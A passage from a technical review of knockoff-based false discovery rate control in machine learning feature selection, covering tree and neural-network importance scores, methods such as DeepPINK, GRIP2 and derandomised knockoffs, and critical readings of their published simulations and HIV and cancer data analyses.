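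The final lists of 18, 17 and 20 features contain the features that at least three of the five learners selected. Age, heart rate, urine output and blood urea nitrogen are on the lists for all three outcomes. The FDR guarantee covers each learner's list but not the final lists. A null feature enters a final list only if at least three learners select it, so if the five learners' lists are each about as long as the final list and a tenth of the features in each are null, up to a sixth of the features in the final list could be null.

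The paper also reports a q-value for each feature, the lowest target level at which the filter would select it. For 7-day mortality, 13 of the 18 features have the same q-value, 0.0125. With five copies, a group of 16 features gets this value when no copy beats its original, because $(1/5)/16 = 0.0125$. The q-value reflects how many features did well together, so it does not rank age against heart rate.

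### A comparison of fourteen methods

Melikechi and colleagues compared knockoffs with their own method, *integrated path stability selection* (IPSS). IPSS trains a learner on many random halves of the rows and counts how often each feature's importance score exceeds a threshold, over a range of thresholds. It uses these frequencies to bound the expected number of false positives. IPSS doesn't require knockoff copies or a known feature distribution, but the bound relies on an assumption about how often an irrelevant feature is selected on both halves by chance.

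The study covered 14 methods, including IPSS with boosting and with forests, and knockoffs with a linear model, the lasso, a forest, boosted trees and DeepPINK, a neural network method. One set of simulations had 250 or 500 rows and 500 Gaussian features, and the knockoff methods used the true feature distribution. Between 5 and 15 features were relevant, and each affected the outcome through a bell-shaped curve. Another set used the real activity levels of 500, 2,000 or 5,000 genes in 500 ovarian cancer patients. In these simulations, 10 to 30 genes were relevant, and they affected the outcome in groups through random nonlinear functions. Each experiment had 100 trials.

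At a target FDR of 10%, with 500 rows, Gaussian features and a numeric outcome, IPSS found 70% of the relevant features with boosting and 40% with forests. Every other method with false discovery control found almost none. In the Gaussian experiments, knockoffs found almost nothing except with forests, and then only at higher FDR targets.

Much of this gap comes from the threshold rule. At $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ must select at least ten features or none. The Gaussian experiments drew the number of relevant features uniformly from the integers 5 to 15, so in nearly half of the trials there were too few true discoveries to reach ten. IPSS has no such minimum. Knockoffs at a 10% target are a poor choice when the analyst expects fewer than about 20 relevant features, whichever learner supplies the scores.

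The dilution of splits also contributes. In the supplement to their preprint, Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024) report that the knockoff methods often had extremely low power without a preliminary screening step. For forest knockoffs, they therefore ran a forest three times on the full data, kept the 200 features with the highest average scores, and made copies of only those. This shrinks the augmented table from as many as 10,000 columns to 400.

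But they used the same outcomes for the screening and for the filter, which favours the surviving originals over their copies. The results fit this explanation. Knockoffs with forests and with the lasso exceeded the target FDR where the screening was most severe, with 5,000 genes and, to a lesser extent, with 2,000, but stayed within it with 500. Approximate copies may also have contributed, since the gene experiments used the default Gaussian recipe.

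The plots do not include boosted-tree knockoffs. Melikechi and colleagues used the software published by Jiang and colleagues and found that it far exceeded the target FDR despite extensive tuning. This is consistent with a fault in how the software computes $W$, and is little evidence against boosted trees in general, given what Mohamed and Lee achieved. The importance test of Janitza and colleagues usually had an FDR above 75% in the gene experiments.

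The knockoff methods gave erratic results on real cancer data. Among 442 ovarian cancer patients with measurements of 585 small RNA molecules, no version of knockoffs selected anything related to survival, even at a target FDR of 50%, while IPSS selected eight molecules with boosting and six with forests. Among 625 patients with glioma, a brain cancer, forest knockoffs selected 37 of 10,058 genes at the same target. In cross-validation on the glioma data, models using more than 40 genes from forest or lasso knockoffs predicted survival worse than models using 10 to 20 genes from IPSS with forests.

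The comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, and its sample sizes are small by machine learning standards. With 10,000 simulated patients and only 88 features, Wang and colleagues found nearly all the relevant features using forest knockoffs. DeepPINK did worst in almost every experiment. Melikechi and colleagues attribute this to neural networks needing tens of thousands of rows to compete with trees on this kind of tabular data.

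## Importance scores from neural networks

Unlike tree learners, neural networks have no built-in importance scores, and the obvious way to compute scores from them works badly with knockoffs. Most neural knockoff methods therefore change the network or its training, and some lose part of the false discovery guarantee as a result.

### Why a plain network selects so little

The simplest approach is to feed all $2p$ columns of the augmented data into a *multilayer perceptron*, a network in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. To score a column, the analyst multiplies the weights along each path from that column to the output and adds up the products. When *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach, the FDR mostly stayed below the target, but power was low. With 200 or 400 features and a nonlinear outcome, the filter found no relevant feature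 in any of 20 simulated data sets.

Lu and colleagues blame the lack of direct competition between a feature and its copy. The number of weights probably matters too. Their largest test had 3,000 features and 1,000 rows. Adding the copies gives 6,000 columns, so a first hidden layer of 3,000 units, the width they used, needs 18 million weights. Many settings of those weights fit 1,000 rows about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which one training reaches.

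A feature and its copy start from different random weights, so part of the difference between their scores comes from initialization. This noise favours neither column, so it does not raise the FDR, but it reduces power because more copies score much higher than their originals. The network can also split a feature's effect between the original and the copy, since the two are usually correlated.

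### A layer that pairs each feature with its copy

Lu and colleagues' own method, DeepPINK, puts an extra layer in front of the network. The layer has one unit for each feature, and that unit receives only the feature and its copy:

$$f_j = z_j X_j + \tilde z_j \tilde X_j.$$

The rest of the network receives only the $p$ sums $f_1, \dots, f_p$, not the originals and copies separately. Two hidden layers of $p$ units follow, with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights. For each feature $j$, training sets just two weights that determine how much of $f_j$ comes from the original and how much from the copy.

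Both weights start from the same value. This treats the two columns alike, as the flip-sign property requires, and means that any difference between the final $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ comes from training rather than from noise in the starting values.

The score has to compare feature $j$ with the other features as well as with its own copy. Let $a^{(0)}$ be the vector of weights that connect each $f_j$ to the rest of the network, and let $A^{(1)}, A^{(2)}, A^{(3)}$ be the weight matrices of the following layers. Lu and colleagues define

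$$w = a^{(0)} \odot \left(A^{(1)} A^{(2)} A^{(3)}\right), \qquad Z_j = z_j w_j, \qquad \tilde Z_j = \tilde z_j w_j, \qquad W_j = Z_j^2 - \tilde Z_j^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With $z_j = 0.8$, $\tilde z_j = 0.3$ and $w_j = 2$, the scores are 1.6 and 0.6, and $W_j = 2.56 - 0.36 = 2.2$. Since the original and the copy share $w_j$, the pair of weights alone decides the sign of $W_j$, and $w_j$ affects only its size.

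The product of weight matrices is a crude summary of a nonlinear network. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the network computes $|f_j|$ by adding two such units, one with an incoming weight of $+1$ and one with $-1$. The output depends on $f_j$, but the products of the weights along the two paths are $+1$ and $-1$, so $w_j = 0$ and feature $j$ can never be selected. Trained weights rarely cancel exactly, but a feature whose high and low values have the same effect can still be ranked too low.

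Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK with 1,000 rows, 50 to 3,000 features, a target FDR of 20% and the knockoff+ threshold. In one design the outcome was a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise, and in the other, a *single-index model*, it was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 features, plus noise. They compared DeepPINK with the plain network, a random forest scored by Gini importance, a linear support vector machine, and DeepLIFT, which scores each input by how a network's output changes when that input moves away from a reference value. The table gives power with 3,000 features and the highest FDR each method reached in any setting.

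| Method | Power, linear | Power, single-index | Highest FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Plain network | 43% | 31% | 29% |
| DeepLIFT | 46% | 44% | 32% |
| Random forest | 65% | 17% | 11% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Lu and colleagues write that the plain network and DeepLIFT control the FDR at the target level, but their results show FDRs above it. Chance may explain some of the excess, since each figure averages only 20 repetitions. The knockoff copies were also inexact, because Lu and colleagues estimated the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) from the same 1,000 rows.

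The test was also easy. Neighbouring features had a correlation of only −0.4, and all other pairs were uncorrelated. In the linear design, the relevant features contributed roughly a hundred times as much variance to the outcome as the noise did, and in the single-index design the ratio was far larger. Melikechi and colleagues, who used at most 500 rows, found DeepPINK the worst method in almost every experiment. The 2018 figures are best read as evidence that the pairing layer lets a network succeed on data where it otherwise fails, but they are a poor guide to DeepPINK's power on noisy data.

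### Learned copies and gates

DeepLINK, a 2021 successor to DeepPINK from an overlapping team, keeps the paired network but replaces the Gaussian copies with copies from an autoencoder. Oh and Lee (2024) observed that DeepPINK often selects nothing when signals are weak, so their method, *DeepPIG*, adds a gate to the network for every original and every copy. Each gate multiplies its column by a number between 0 and 1, which training adjusts and random noise perturbs. A penalty on open gates leads training to close unneeded ones. DeepPIG's importance score is DeepPINK's squared score multiplied by the gate's parameter.

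In the DeepPIG paper's simulations, which used 1,000 rows and 500 features, 10 of them relevant, the method stayed within the target FDR of 20%. At small effect sizes it found clearly more of the relevant features than DeepPINK in three of the four designs. In the fourth, a nonlinear design where a larger coefficient does not always mean a stronger signal, it had an advantage only at the largest coefficients.

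Part of this gain may come from a training procedure that weakens the guarantee. DeepPIG first trains on the original features alone, with zeros in place of their knockoff copies. When the validation error stops improving, it restores the weights from halfway through this phase, gives each copy the same pair weight as its original, and continues training with both. By then the deeper layers have adapted to the originals, including the chance patterns in null ones. Swapping a null feature with its copy before training would make the deeper layers adapt to the copy instead, so the other features' scores would also change and the flip-sign property would fail.

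Oh and Lee tried returning to the point 30%, 50% or 90% of the way through the first phase. DeepPIG selected more features when the point was later, and when it was too late, the method no longer controlled the FDR. The stopping rule also depends on the labels, because training ends only when a $t$-test no longer finds that the originals score higher than the copies on average. The evidence for DeepPIG's error control therefore comes from simulations, even when the copies are exact.

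### Weights or gradients

DiffKnock, whose copies come from a diffusion model, also uses a paired network. Ge and Lu rescale each pair of weights so that $|z_j| + |\tilde z_j| = 1$ and compute two different statistics from the trained network. Their *filter statistic* is DeepPINK's, $w_j^2 (z_j^2 - \tilde z_j^2)$. Their *gradient statistic* measures how quickly the loss $L$, the error that training minimises, changes with each column:

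$$W_j^{\text{grad}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left( \left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial X_{ij}}\right| - \left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \tilde X_{ij}}\right| \right).$$

The two are more alike than they look. Both columns reach the network only through $f_j$, so by the chain rule the derivative for the original is $z_j$ times the derivative for $f_j$, and the derivative for the copy is $\tilde z_j$ times the same quantity. If $g_j$ is the average absolute derivative for $f_j$, then

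$$W_j^{\text{grad}} = g_j\,(|z_j| - |\tilde z_j|), \qquad W_j^{\text{filter}} = w_j^2\,(|z_j| - |\tilde z_j|).$$

In any one trained network, a feature that scores higher than its knockoff copy on one statistic also does so on the other. The statistics differ only in the multiplier, and so in how they rank the pairs. The gradient accounts for the ReLU units at the actual data points, while the product of weights does not.

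Ge and Lu compared the gradient and filter statistics in simulations where five of the 50 features were relevant. On an outcome that mixed linear, saturating, squared and exponential effects, the gradient statistic had nearly full power at moderate signal strength, while the filter statistic's power stayed between 40% and 60%. On an outcome that passed through several nonlinear transformations in turn, the gradient statistic again had nearly full power and the filter statistic had less than 40%. On a polynomial outcome, the filter statistic did better, with power near 80% for strong signals.

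The statistics differ less than these gaps suggest. With five relevant features and $q = 0.2$, knockoff+ must select at least five features or none. If one null feature's copy ranks above the weakest relevant feature, the filter will often return nothing, so a modest difference in ranking can produce a large difference in average power. The copies in this study also lacked the required correlations with the originals, so the absolute figures mean little. The comparison between the statistics is more reliable because both used the same copies.

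For a numeric outcome, the derivative of the loss contains the prediction error as a factor, so rows that the network fits well contribute almost nothing to the gradient statistic. If the network fits every training row perfectly, the gradient is zero for every column.

Ge and Lu analyzed gene expression in 570 mouse immune cells, some exposed to a bacterial toxin, and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits. In each split, they used half of the cells only to screen the genes and 228 others to train the network. With 50 screened genes, both the filter and gradient statistics picked *Ccl3*, a well-known inflammation gene, in about nine splits out of ten. With 500 screened genes, the filter statistic picked its most frequent gene in 35% of the splits, and the gradient statistic picked its own in only 3%. Overfitting may explain these results, because a network with 1,000 input columns and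 228 rows can fit the outcome almost perfectly.

Ge and Lu suggest computing both statistics on the same copies and combining the rankings. Reporting only the longer list invalidates the guarantee, for the same reason that trying several random seeds and keeping the best result does.

### Averaging over many penalties

Paired networks have more trouble when correlation is high. If a copy is nearly identical to its original, their two pair weights start equal and get nearly equal updates, so they separate slowly. Zou and Tian (2026) also point out in *GRIP2* that, in any network trained under one fixed penalty, the penalty's strength determines which column stays in the model when several correlated columns can explain the outcome about equally well. A slightly different strength might keep another.

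GRIP2 drops the pairing layer and feeds all $2p$ columns into an ordinary network. Each column $j$ has a vector $v_j$ of weights that connect it to the first hidden layer. If all of these weights are zero, the network cannot use the column, so the length $\|v_j\|$ is a natural measure of how active the column is. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{2p} \|v_j\|^a + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\text{deeper weights}\|^2.$$

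Without the last term, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the first-layer weights and enlarging the deeper weights to compensate, which would make the lengths meaningless.

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $a$, between 0.1 and 1, sets its shape. With $a = 1$, the penalty pulls every column towards zero with the same force, whatever its length. With $a = 0.1$, the force is about $6.3\lambda$ on a column of length 0.01 but only $0.1\lambda$ on a column of length 1. A small $a$ therefore shrinks weak columns to zero and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged, and it tends to keep only one of a group of correlated columns.

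Zou and Tian average each column's length over a range of $\lambda$ and $a$. A relevant feature should stay active under most settings, while a null feature that merely correlates with it should be active only occasionally. Training a separate network for every setting would take too much computation, so they split a single training run into short blocks (25 steps in most experiments). They draw a new $\lambda$ and $a$ at random at the start of each block and record every $\|v_j\|$ at the end. With 25-step blocks, a run of 5,000 steps gives 200 snapshots. The knockoff statistic $W_j$ is the average length for feature $j$ minus the average for its knockoff copy.

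The block must be long enough for the first layer to adjust to the new penalty, but the rest of the network does not need to converge. The random starting weights, the penalties and their schedule treat all columns alike. The flip-sign property therefore holds in distribution, and the guarantee depends only on the knockoff copies.

The main simulation has 20,000 rows and 500 Gaussian features. Features $d$ places apart have correlation $\rho^d$. Every fifth feature is relevant, so each relevant feature has null neighbours that are correlated with it. The outcome is the sine of a weighted sum, plus noise with five times the variance of the signal. At $\rho = 0.8$, Zou and Tian's method gives each knockoff copy a correlation of about 0.78 with its original.

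All methods kept the FDR within the target, as exact copies guarantee. The competing methods, which included DeepPINK, SHAP scores, a gradient score and a lasso, lost power as the correlation rose, most sharply above 0.6. At $\rho = 0.8$ and a target of 10%, GRIP2 had the highest power, and DeepPINK selected almost nothing. Averaging the competitors' scores over several random seeds helped little, which supports the diagnosis that they lost power because correlated columns substituted for one another under a fixed penalty, more than because of unlucky starting weights.

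Zou and Tian then took real features from smartphone motion sensors, removed some of the most redundant ones, and made approximate Gaussian knockoff copies of the rest. They simulated the outcome with a random two-layer network. GRIP2 stayed within every target FDR and had the highest power, while DeepPINK and the lasso often exceeded the target. Some scores are more sensitive than others to flaws in approximate copies, and nobody has shown that GRIP2's score is robust to them on other data.

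### The HIV-1 drug resistance test

Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK, and Zou and Tian tested GRIP2, on real data from the same HIV-1 database. Each row is a virus sample, the outcome is the logarithm of its measured resistance to one drug, and each feature records whether the sample has a particular mutation. Virologists separately keep a list of *treatment-selected mutations*, which are associated with treatment by a class of drugs. As a partial check, researchers compare the positions of the mutations a method selects with the positions on this list.

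The list is an imperfect reference, since a mutation outside it may still affect resistance. The check also counts positions on the viral protein, whereas the FDR guarantee applies to individual mutations, and several mutations can share a position.

Lu and colleagues ran DeepPINK for 13 drugs at a target false discovery rate of 20%. For 9 drugs, it found at least as many listed positions as the original linear knockoff filter, with a similar share of selections off the list. For 10, it found at least as many as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which selected many more positions off the list. For amprenavir, all 18 positions DeepPINK selected were on the list. DeepPINK's Gaussian copies are the wrong kind for these yes-or-no features, so the comparison with the list is the only real evidence that its error rate was acceptable.

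Zou and Tian used the same source but only the seven protease inhibitors, with a much stricter target of 5%. The table gives the averages over 50 runs of the analysis for each drug, with the list taken as the truth.

| Method | Power | Share of selections off the list |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Lasso | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| SHAP | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Gradient score | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% |

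DeepPINK's fall from 18 correct positions for one drug to none for any drug is partly explained by the minimum number of selections knockoff+ requires. That minimum is five at $q = 0.2$ and 20 at $q = 0.05$, so every method here must often have returned an empty list. For the drug atazanavir, the lasso found nothing in 50 attempts and GRIP2 averaged 5.8%.

GRIP2's lead over the lasso is about as large as the standard error of either figure. GRIP2 was well ahead for nelfinavir (39.6% against 20.9%) but well behind for lopinavir (10.6% against 26.4%). The 50 repetitions all used the same virus samples and varied only the knockoff copies and the random numbers in training, so the standard errors leave out the uncertainty from having only one set of samples.

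More importantly, Zou and Tian shrank the network to a single hidden unit for this test. That makes it a weighted sum passed through one nonlinear function, which is very close to linear regression. They note that simple additive models have a strong record on these data. The result is modest evidence for averaging over penalties, but no evidence that a deep network finds mutations that a linear model misses.

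### Copies made for linear regression

DeepPINK and GRIP2 have the full finite-sample guarantee of knockoff+ when the copies are exact, however the outcome depends on the features and however badly the network fits. If the copies are estimated, they have only the weaker bounds that allow for errors in the feature distribution. Some recent work on networks has neither guarantee, because it uses the fixed-design copies that Barber and Candès invented for linear regression.

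Fixed-design knockoffs need no model of the feature distribution. The method computes them from the observed features so that their sample correlations, with the original features and with one another, meet the knockoff requirement exactly. This requires at least twice as many rows as features. The proof of FDR control assumes a linear outcome with Gaussian noise and scores that depend on the data only through the inner products of columns with each other and with the outcome. Scores from a nonlinear network depend on much more, such as whether a column is skewed, so the proof does not cover them.

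Zou and Tian made their HIV copies this way, so their theorem does not cover that test. It also does not cover the method in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026), which uses fixed-design copies throughout. As in the lasso path, Liao, Shi and Xie train the network under many values of a penalty and record, for every weight, the largest penalty at which it is still nonzero. A column's score is the sum of these values over its first-layer weights, and $W_j$ is the signed maximum.

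A second version also multiplies in the weights of the deeper layers, as DeepPINK does. A third trains the network ten times and keeps the features selected in at least half of the runs. This combined selection has no guarantee, even if the selection from each run does.

Liao and colleagues set a target FDR of 10% and ran each setting ten times. On independent Gaussian features, the FDR mostly stayed near or below the target, but the voted list had an FDR of 29% in a three-class problem with 10 relevant features out of 100. On strongly skewed features drawn from a gamma distribution, the FDR often exceeded the target and reached 29% in a problem with 10 relevant features out of 50. They conclude that their results do not guarantee finite-sample FDR control for arbitrary features.

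The skewed case fails even though the features are independent, so missing correlations cannot be the cause. For independent features, a fixed-design copy is close to pure Gaussian noise. A ReLU network responds differently to a skewed original and its symmetric copy, so a null feature's importance score need not be similar to its copy's.

Some of the supplementary tables also contain mistakes. One column lists 200 relevant variables out of 150. Another lists 150 out of 150 and shows an FDR of up to 25%, although the FDR must be zero when there are no null features to select.

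Liao and colleagues use the plain knockoff threshold, which can allow a false discovery rate (FDR) above the target. Their breast cancer example has 569 patients, 30 features and a target of 1%. Knockoff+ would need at least 100 selections to reach that target, so it could never select anything from 30 features. The plain threshold selected 13 features with the first version of the score. It controls a modified FDR, which adds $1/q = 100$ to the number of selected features in the denominator, so even full control at 1% would allow an average of about one false feature in a list of this length. That is an FDR of perhaps 8%.

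### A guarantee without copies

Making good copies is often the hardest part of a knockoff analysis. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need them. It splits the rows into two halves and trains the same kind of network on each. In each half, the score $\xi_j$ of feature $j$ is the sum over rows of the signed derivative of the network's output with respect to that feature.

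A relevant feature should push the output in the same direction in both networks. A null feature's derivative is as likely to be positive as negative, so its two signs agree only half the time. Sawaya therefore gives each feature a *mirror statistic*, for instance

$$M_j = \mathrm{sign}(\xi_{j1}\,\xi_{j2}) \cdot \min(|\xi_{j1}|, |\xi_{j2}|),$$

and chooses the cutoff as plain knockoff does. The other half of the data plays the part of the copy.

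The proof that null features have symmetric scores uses rotations. If we rotate the table of features and the network's starting weights together, in a way that leaves the outcome unchanged, training goes through the same steps with rotated weights and ends with a rotated vector of derivatives. If the rotated table and weights are as probable as the originals, the derivatives of the null features point in a random direction. With many features, each null derivative then behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero.

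This holds for any number of rows and any network depth or width, even if the network has not converged. The first layer must be fully connected, but later layers can include convolutions, recurrent layers or attention.

The price is a set of assumptions, several of them strict:

- The outcome depends on the features only through some weighted sums, and there are far fewer sums than features.
- The distribution of the features does not change under the rotations in the proof. This allows heavy tails and dependent rows but rules out many patterns of correlation, and also discrete features.
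- The starting weights of the first layer have a rotation-invariant distribution, such as independent Gaussian values. The learning rates, the batches and the number of training steps do not depend on the data, so stopping when the validation error is lowest falls outside the theorem.
- The two halves of the data are independent.
- Relevant features dominate the top of the ranking.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Sawaya states it as an inequality between the target level, the share of relevant features among the largest $|M_j|$, and the share of those relevant features that have a positive sign. At a target of 10%, relevant features must have positive signs more than 91% of the time. Even if their signs are always positive, they must make up more than 82% of the features with the largest $|M_j|$, a group whose size is a fixed fraction of all features. The theorem therefore does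 not apply when a handful of genes among thousands matter, which is the usual reason for selecting features. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than knockoff+'s, because it bounds the FDR by the target only in the limit of infinitely many features, not for a given data set.

Sawaya tested the method on 500 independent Gaussian features, half of them relevant, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The table gives the power of three architectures and of DeepLINK, averaged over 20 runs.

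| Rows | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | DeepLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 83% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 55% | 64% | 47% |
| 500 | 3% | 6% | 4% | 0.3% |

All four had an FDR of at most about 10%. Another competitor, the Neural Gaussian Mirror, which compares versions of each feature with added noise, exceeded the target FDR at 1,000 rows and reached 24% at 500. Sawaya had to run it with shortcuts, including a screening step, which may have contributed to the high FDR.

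Splitting the data halves the number of rows for each network, and the table shows how steeply power falls with fewer rows. Averaging over several random splits can recover some of the lost power. Like DeepPINK's weight product, the signed derivative can also miss a feature that acts through its square. If the feature's values are symmetric around zero, the positive and negative derivatives cancel and its score is close to zero in both halves.

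Sawaya's method has few advantages on data like those in the table. When the features are independent and Gaussian, freshly drawn Gaussian columns are exact knockoff copies, and using them with knockoff+ gives a guarantee for any number of rows and relevant features. The method would be most valuable for data whose distribution is hard to copy, such as the yes-or-no mutations in the HIV test, but the theorem excludes discrete features.

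## Correlated features and selections that change from run to run

A knockoff copy is a random draw, so two runs of the same analysis on the same data can select different features. *Aggregation of Multiple Knockoffs* (Nguyen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2020) simulated a data set with 500 rows and 1,000 features, 60 of them relevant, and ran the filter on it 2,500 times at a target level of 5%. The false discovery proportion varied widely and went above 20% in a small share of runs, while a fair number of runs selected nothing. The FDR guarantee allows this variation because it applies to the average over random copies and data sets.

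When two features are so correlated that they are nearly identical, the data may not show which one matters, so the filter selects neither or picks one almost arbitrarily. Running the filter more times cannot fix this.

### Several copies of each feature

Part of the variation comes from the minimum length of a knockoff+ list. If the number of relevant features is close to $1/q$, a small change in the copies can turn a nearly full list into an empty one. Gimenez and Zou (2018), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, lower the minimum by drawing $\kappa$ copies of every feature jointly. This makes the swap condition stricter, because any rearrangement of a feature and its $\kappa$ copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged.

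The learner scores all the columns at once. For each feature, the program notes which of the $\kappa+1$ columns has the highest score and the gap between that score and the second highest. For a null feature, each column is equally likely to come first, so copies win $\kappa$ times as often as the original does. The estimate of the false discovery proportion at threshold $t$ is therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(1 + \#\{\text{features where a copy wins by at least } t\}\right)}{\#\{\text{features where the original wins by at least } t\}}.$$

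The FDR is at most $q$, as with knockoff+, but the minimum list length falls to $1/(\kappa q)$. At $q = 0.1$, that is ten features with one copy, five with two and four with three. In Gimenez and Zou's simulations, power rose sharply once the number of relevant features passed these minimums. They also drew 200 sets of copies for one fixed data set. When the number of relevant features was above the minimum for the filter with several copies, that filter consistently selected a large share of them, while the single-copy filter selected most of them only occasionally.

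The stricter swap condition reduces power somewhat because it forces the copies closer to their originals. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the largest common value of $s$ drops from 0.2 with one copy to 0.15 with two and 0.12 with five. Gimenez and Zou found slightly lower power with more copies when many features were relevant. The copies are still random, so the selected lists still vary between runs, though less than with one copy.

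### Combining the lists from many runs

A simple alternative is to run the ordinary filter many times and keep the features that it selects in most runs. Gimenez and Zou point out that this does not control the FDR. Suppose every run selects 20 features, 2 of them null, so each list is 10% false. The 2 null features are the same every time because they happen to match the outcome in this sample. The 18 relevant ones come from a pool of 45 and change from run to run, so each appears in 40% of the lists. Keeping the features that appear in at least half of the lists leaves only the 2 null ones.

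*Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control* (Xie and Lederer, 2021) takes the union of the lists instead. If the runs use target levels $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that add up to $q$, the union of the knockoff+ lists has an FDR of at most $q$. The union contains no more false discoveries than the separate lists do in total, and it is at least as long as each list, so its proportion of false discoveries is at most the sum of theirs.

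Splitting a 10% FDR level evenly across five runs is valid, but each run then has a 2% level and must select at least 50 features to return any. Xie and Lederer recommend levels of $q$, $q/2$, $q/4$ and so on. For five runs these add up to $1.94q$, so their theorem allows an FDR of up to 19.4% at a nominal 10%. In their simulations, the FDR stayed under control.

They also searched for associations between obesity and 55 groups of gut bacteria in 8,404 people, and the union contained more groups than a single run selected. But the single-run lists at $q = 0.1$ have fewer than ten groups, so they must come from the plain threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

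Nguyen and colleagues combine p-values across 25 runs. In each run, they compute each feature's compound p-value, the one that links knockoff+ to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They then take the 30% quantile of each feature's 25 values, divide it by 0.3, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the results. When they repeated this whole procedure 100 times on the simulated data set above, it never failed as badly as the single runs that selected nothing.

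Their theorem is weaker than the one for a single run. It assumes that the $W$ values of the null features are independent and have the same distribution, which the coin-flip lemma does not guarantee. It also requires a more cautious version of Benjamini–Hochberg and bounds the FDR only by $3.24q$. Nguyen and colleagues used the ordinary version in their experiments, where the FDR stayed below the target. In a study of flowering time in 166 plants, a single run found one gene and the combined runs found three, all supported by earlier research.

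### Derandomised knockoffs

A vote among runs does have a guarantee if the analyst limits the number of false discoveries instead of their proportion. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) starts from a version of the filter that goes through the features from the largest $|W|$ downwards, selects those with positive $W$, and stops at the $v$-th negative $W$. This filter makes at most $v$ false discoveries on average. The paper's method runs it $M$ times with fresh knockoff copies and keeps every feature selected in at least half of the runs.

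Since each run makes at most $v$ false discoveries on average, the selection frequencies of the null features add up to at most $v$ on average. Each null feature in the final list contributes at least 1/2 to that sum, so the list contains at most $2v$ null features on average. This holds for any number of runs and any dependence between them. The argument does not extend to the FDR, because the FDR divides by the number of selected features, which changes from run to run.

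With 31 runs, the bound improves from $2v$ to $v$ if high selection frequencies are less probable than low ones for each null feature. Ren and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations. With 200 rows and 100 features, 30 of them relevant, the derandomised filter had slightly higher power than a single run and varied much less.

The same calculation limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, which suits confirmatory studies. *Confirmatory Biomarker Identification with k-FWER Control Using Derandomized Knockoffs with Cox Regression* (2025) uses it to identify biomarkers with Cox regression, a standard model for survival times.

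### Averaging e-values

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, recovered FDR control by changing what the runs contribute. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. After a run with knockoff+ threshold $T$, Ren and Barber give each selected feature the value

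$$e_j = \frac{p}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -T\}}$$

and every other feature zero. The proof for knockoff+ showed that the ratio $V^+/(1+V^-)$ is at most 1 on average. It follows that the values of all the null features add up to at most $p$ on average. This is a weaker property than being an e-value for each feature separately, but it is enough for FDR control, and averaging over runs preserves it.

The last step is the *e-BH procedure*, a counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ features have an average of $p/(qk)$ or more, and selects the $k$ features with the highest averages. With a single run at level $q$, this gives exactly the knockoff+ list. The FDR is at most $q$ for any number of runs.

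Suppose there are 15 features, $q = 0.2$ and three runs. The first run selects A to G, the second selects A to F and H, and the third selects only A to E. No copy scores higher than its original by more than the threshold in any run, so a feature gets $15/1 = 15$ in each run that selects it.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (each) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
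| F | 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| G | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| H | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

A list of five features needs averages of at least $15/(0.2 \times 5) = 15$, which A to E just reach. A list of six needs averages of at least 12.5, and F averages only 10, so the final list is A to E.

If the third run had selected nothing, the averages of A to F would all be 10, below the 12.5 required for a list of six. The procedure would then return an empty list, although two of the three runs selected seven features each.

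Ren and Barber therefore recommend running each filter at $q/2$ and applying e-BH at $q$. A selected feature's e-value is then about twice what a list of the same length requires, so a feature can go unselected in about half of the runs and still make the final list. They also adjust the threshold rule so that a run that would otherwise select nothing can contribute positive e-values. The final list must still have at least $1/q$ features or none, because no averaged e-value can exceed $p$.

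In simulations with 1,000 rows, 50 runs and a target FDR of 10%, the averaged filter had about the same power as a single run when signals were reasonably strong and less power when they were weak. Its FDR was far below the target. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) attributes the lost power to the averaging, which makes e-BH more conservative than necessary.

Ren and Barber also analysed resistance to the HIV drug lopinavir, using 1,840 virus samples and 219 mutations, and repeated the analysis 50 times. The single-run filter selected many mutations in only some of the repetitions. When they averaged 100 runs in each repetition, nearly every mutation was selected in almost all repetitions or almost none. The single-run lists were longer on average but included more mutations without support in a database of verified resistance mutations.

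The theorem also allows a different generator, learner or random seed in each run, so an analyst who has tried a forest and a neural network can average their e-values instead of choosing between the two lists. Averaging reduces only the randomness of the procedure. A new sample of patients would still give a different list, and if a generator misses a dependence between features, every run that uses it will have the same error.

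### Testing groups of similar features

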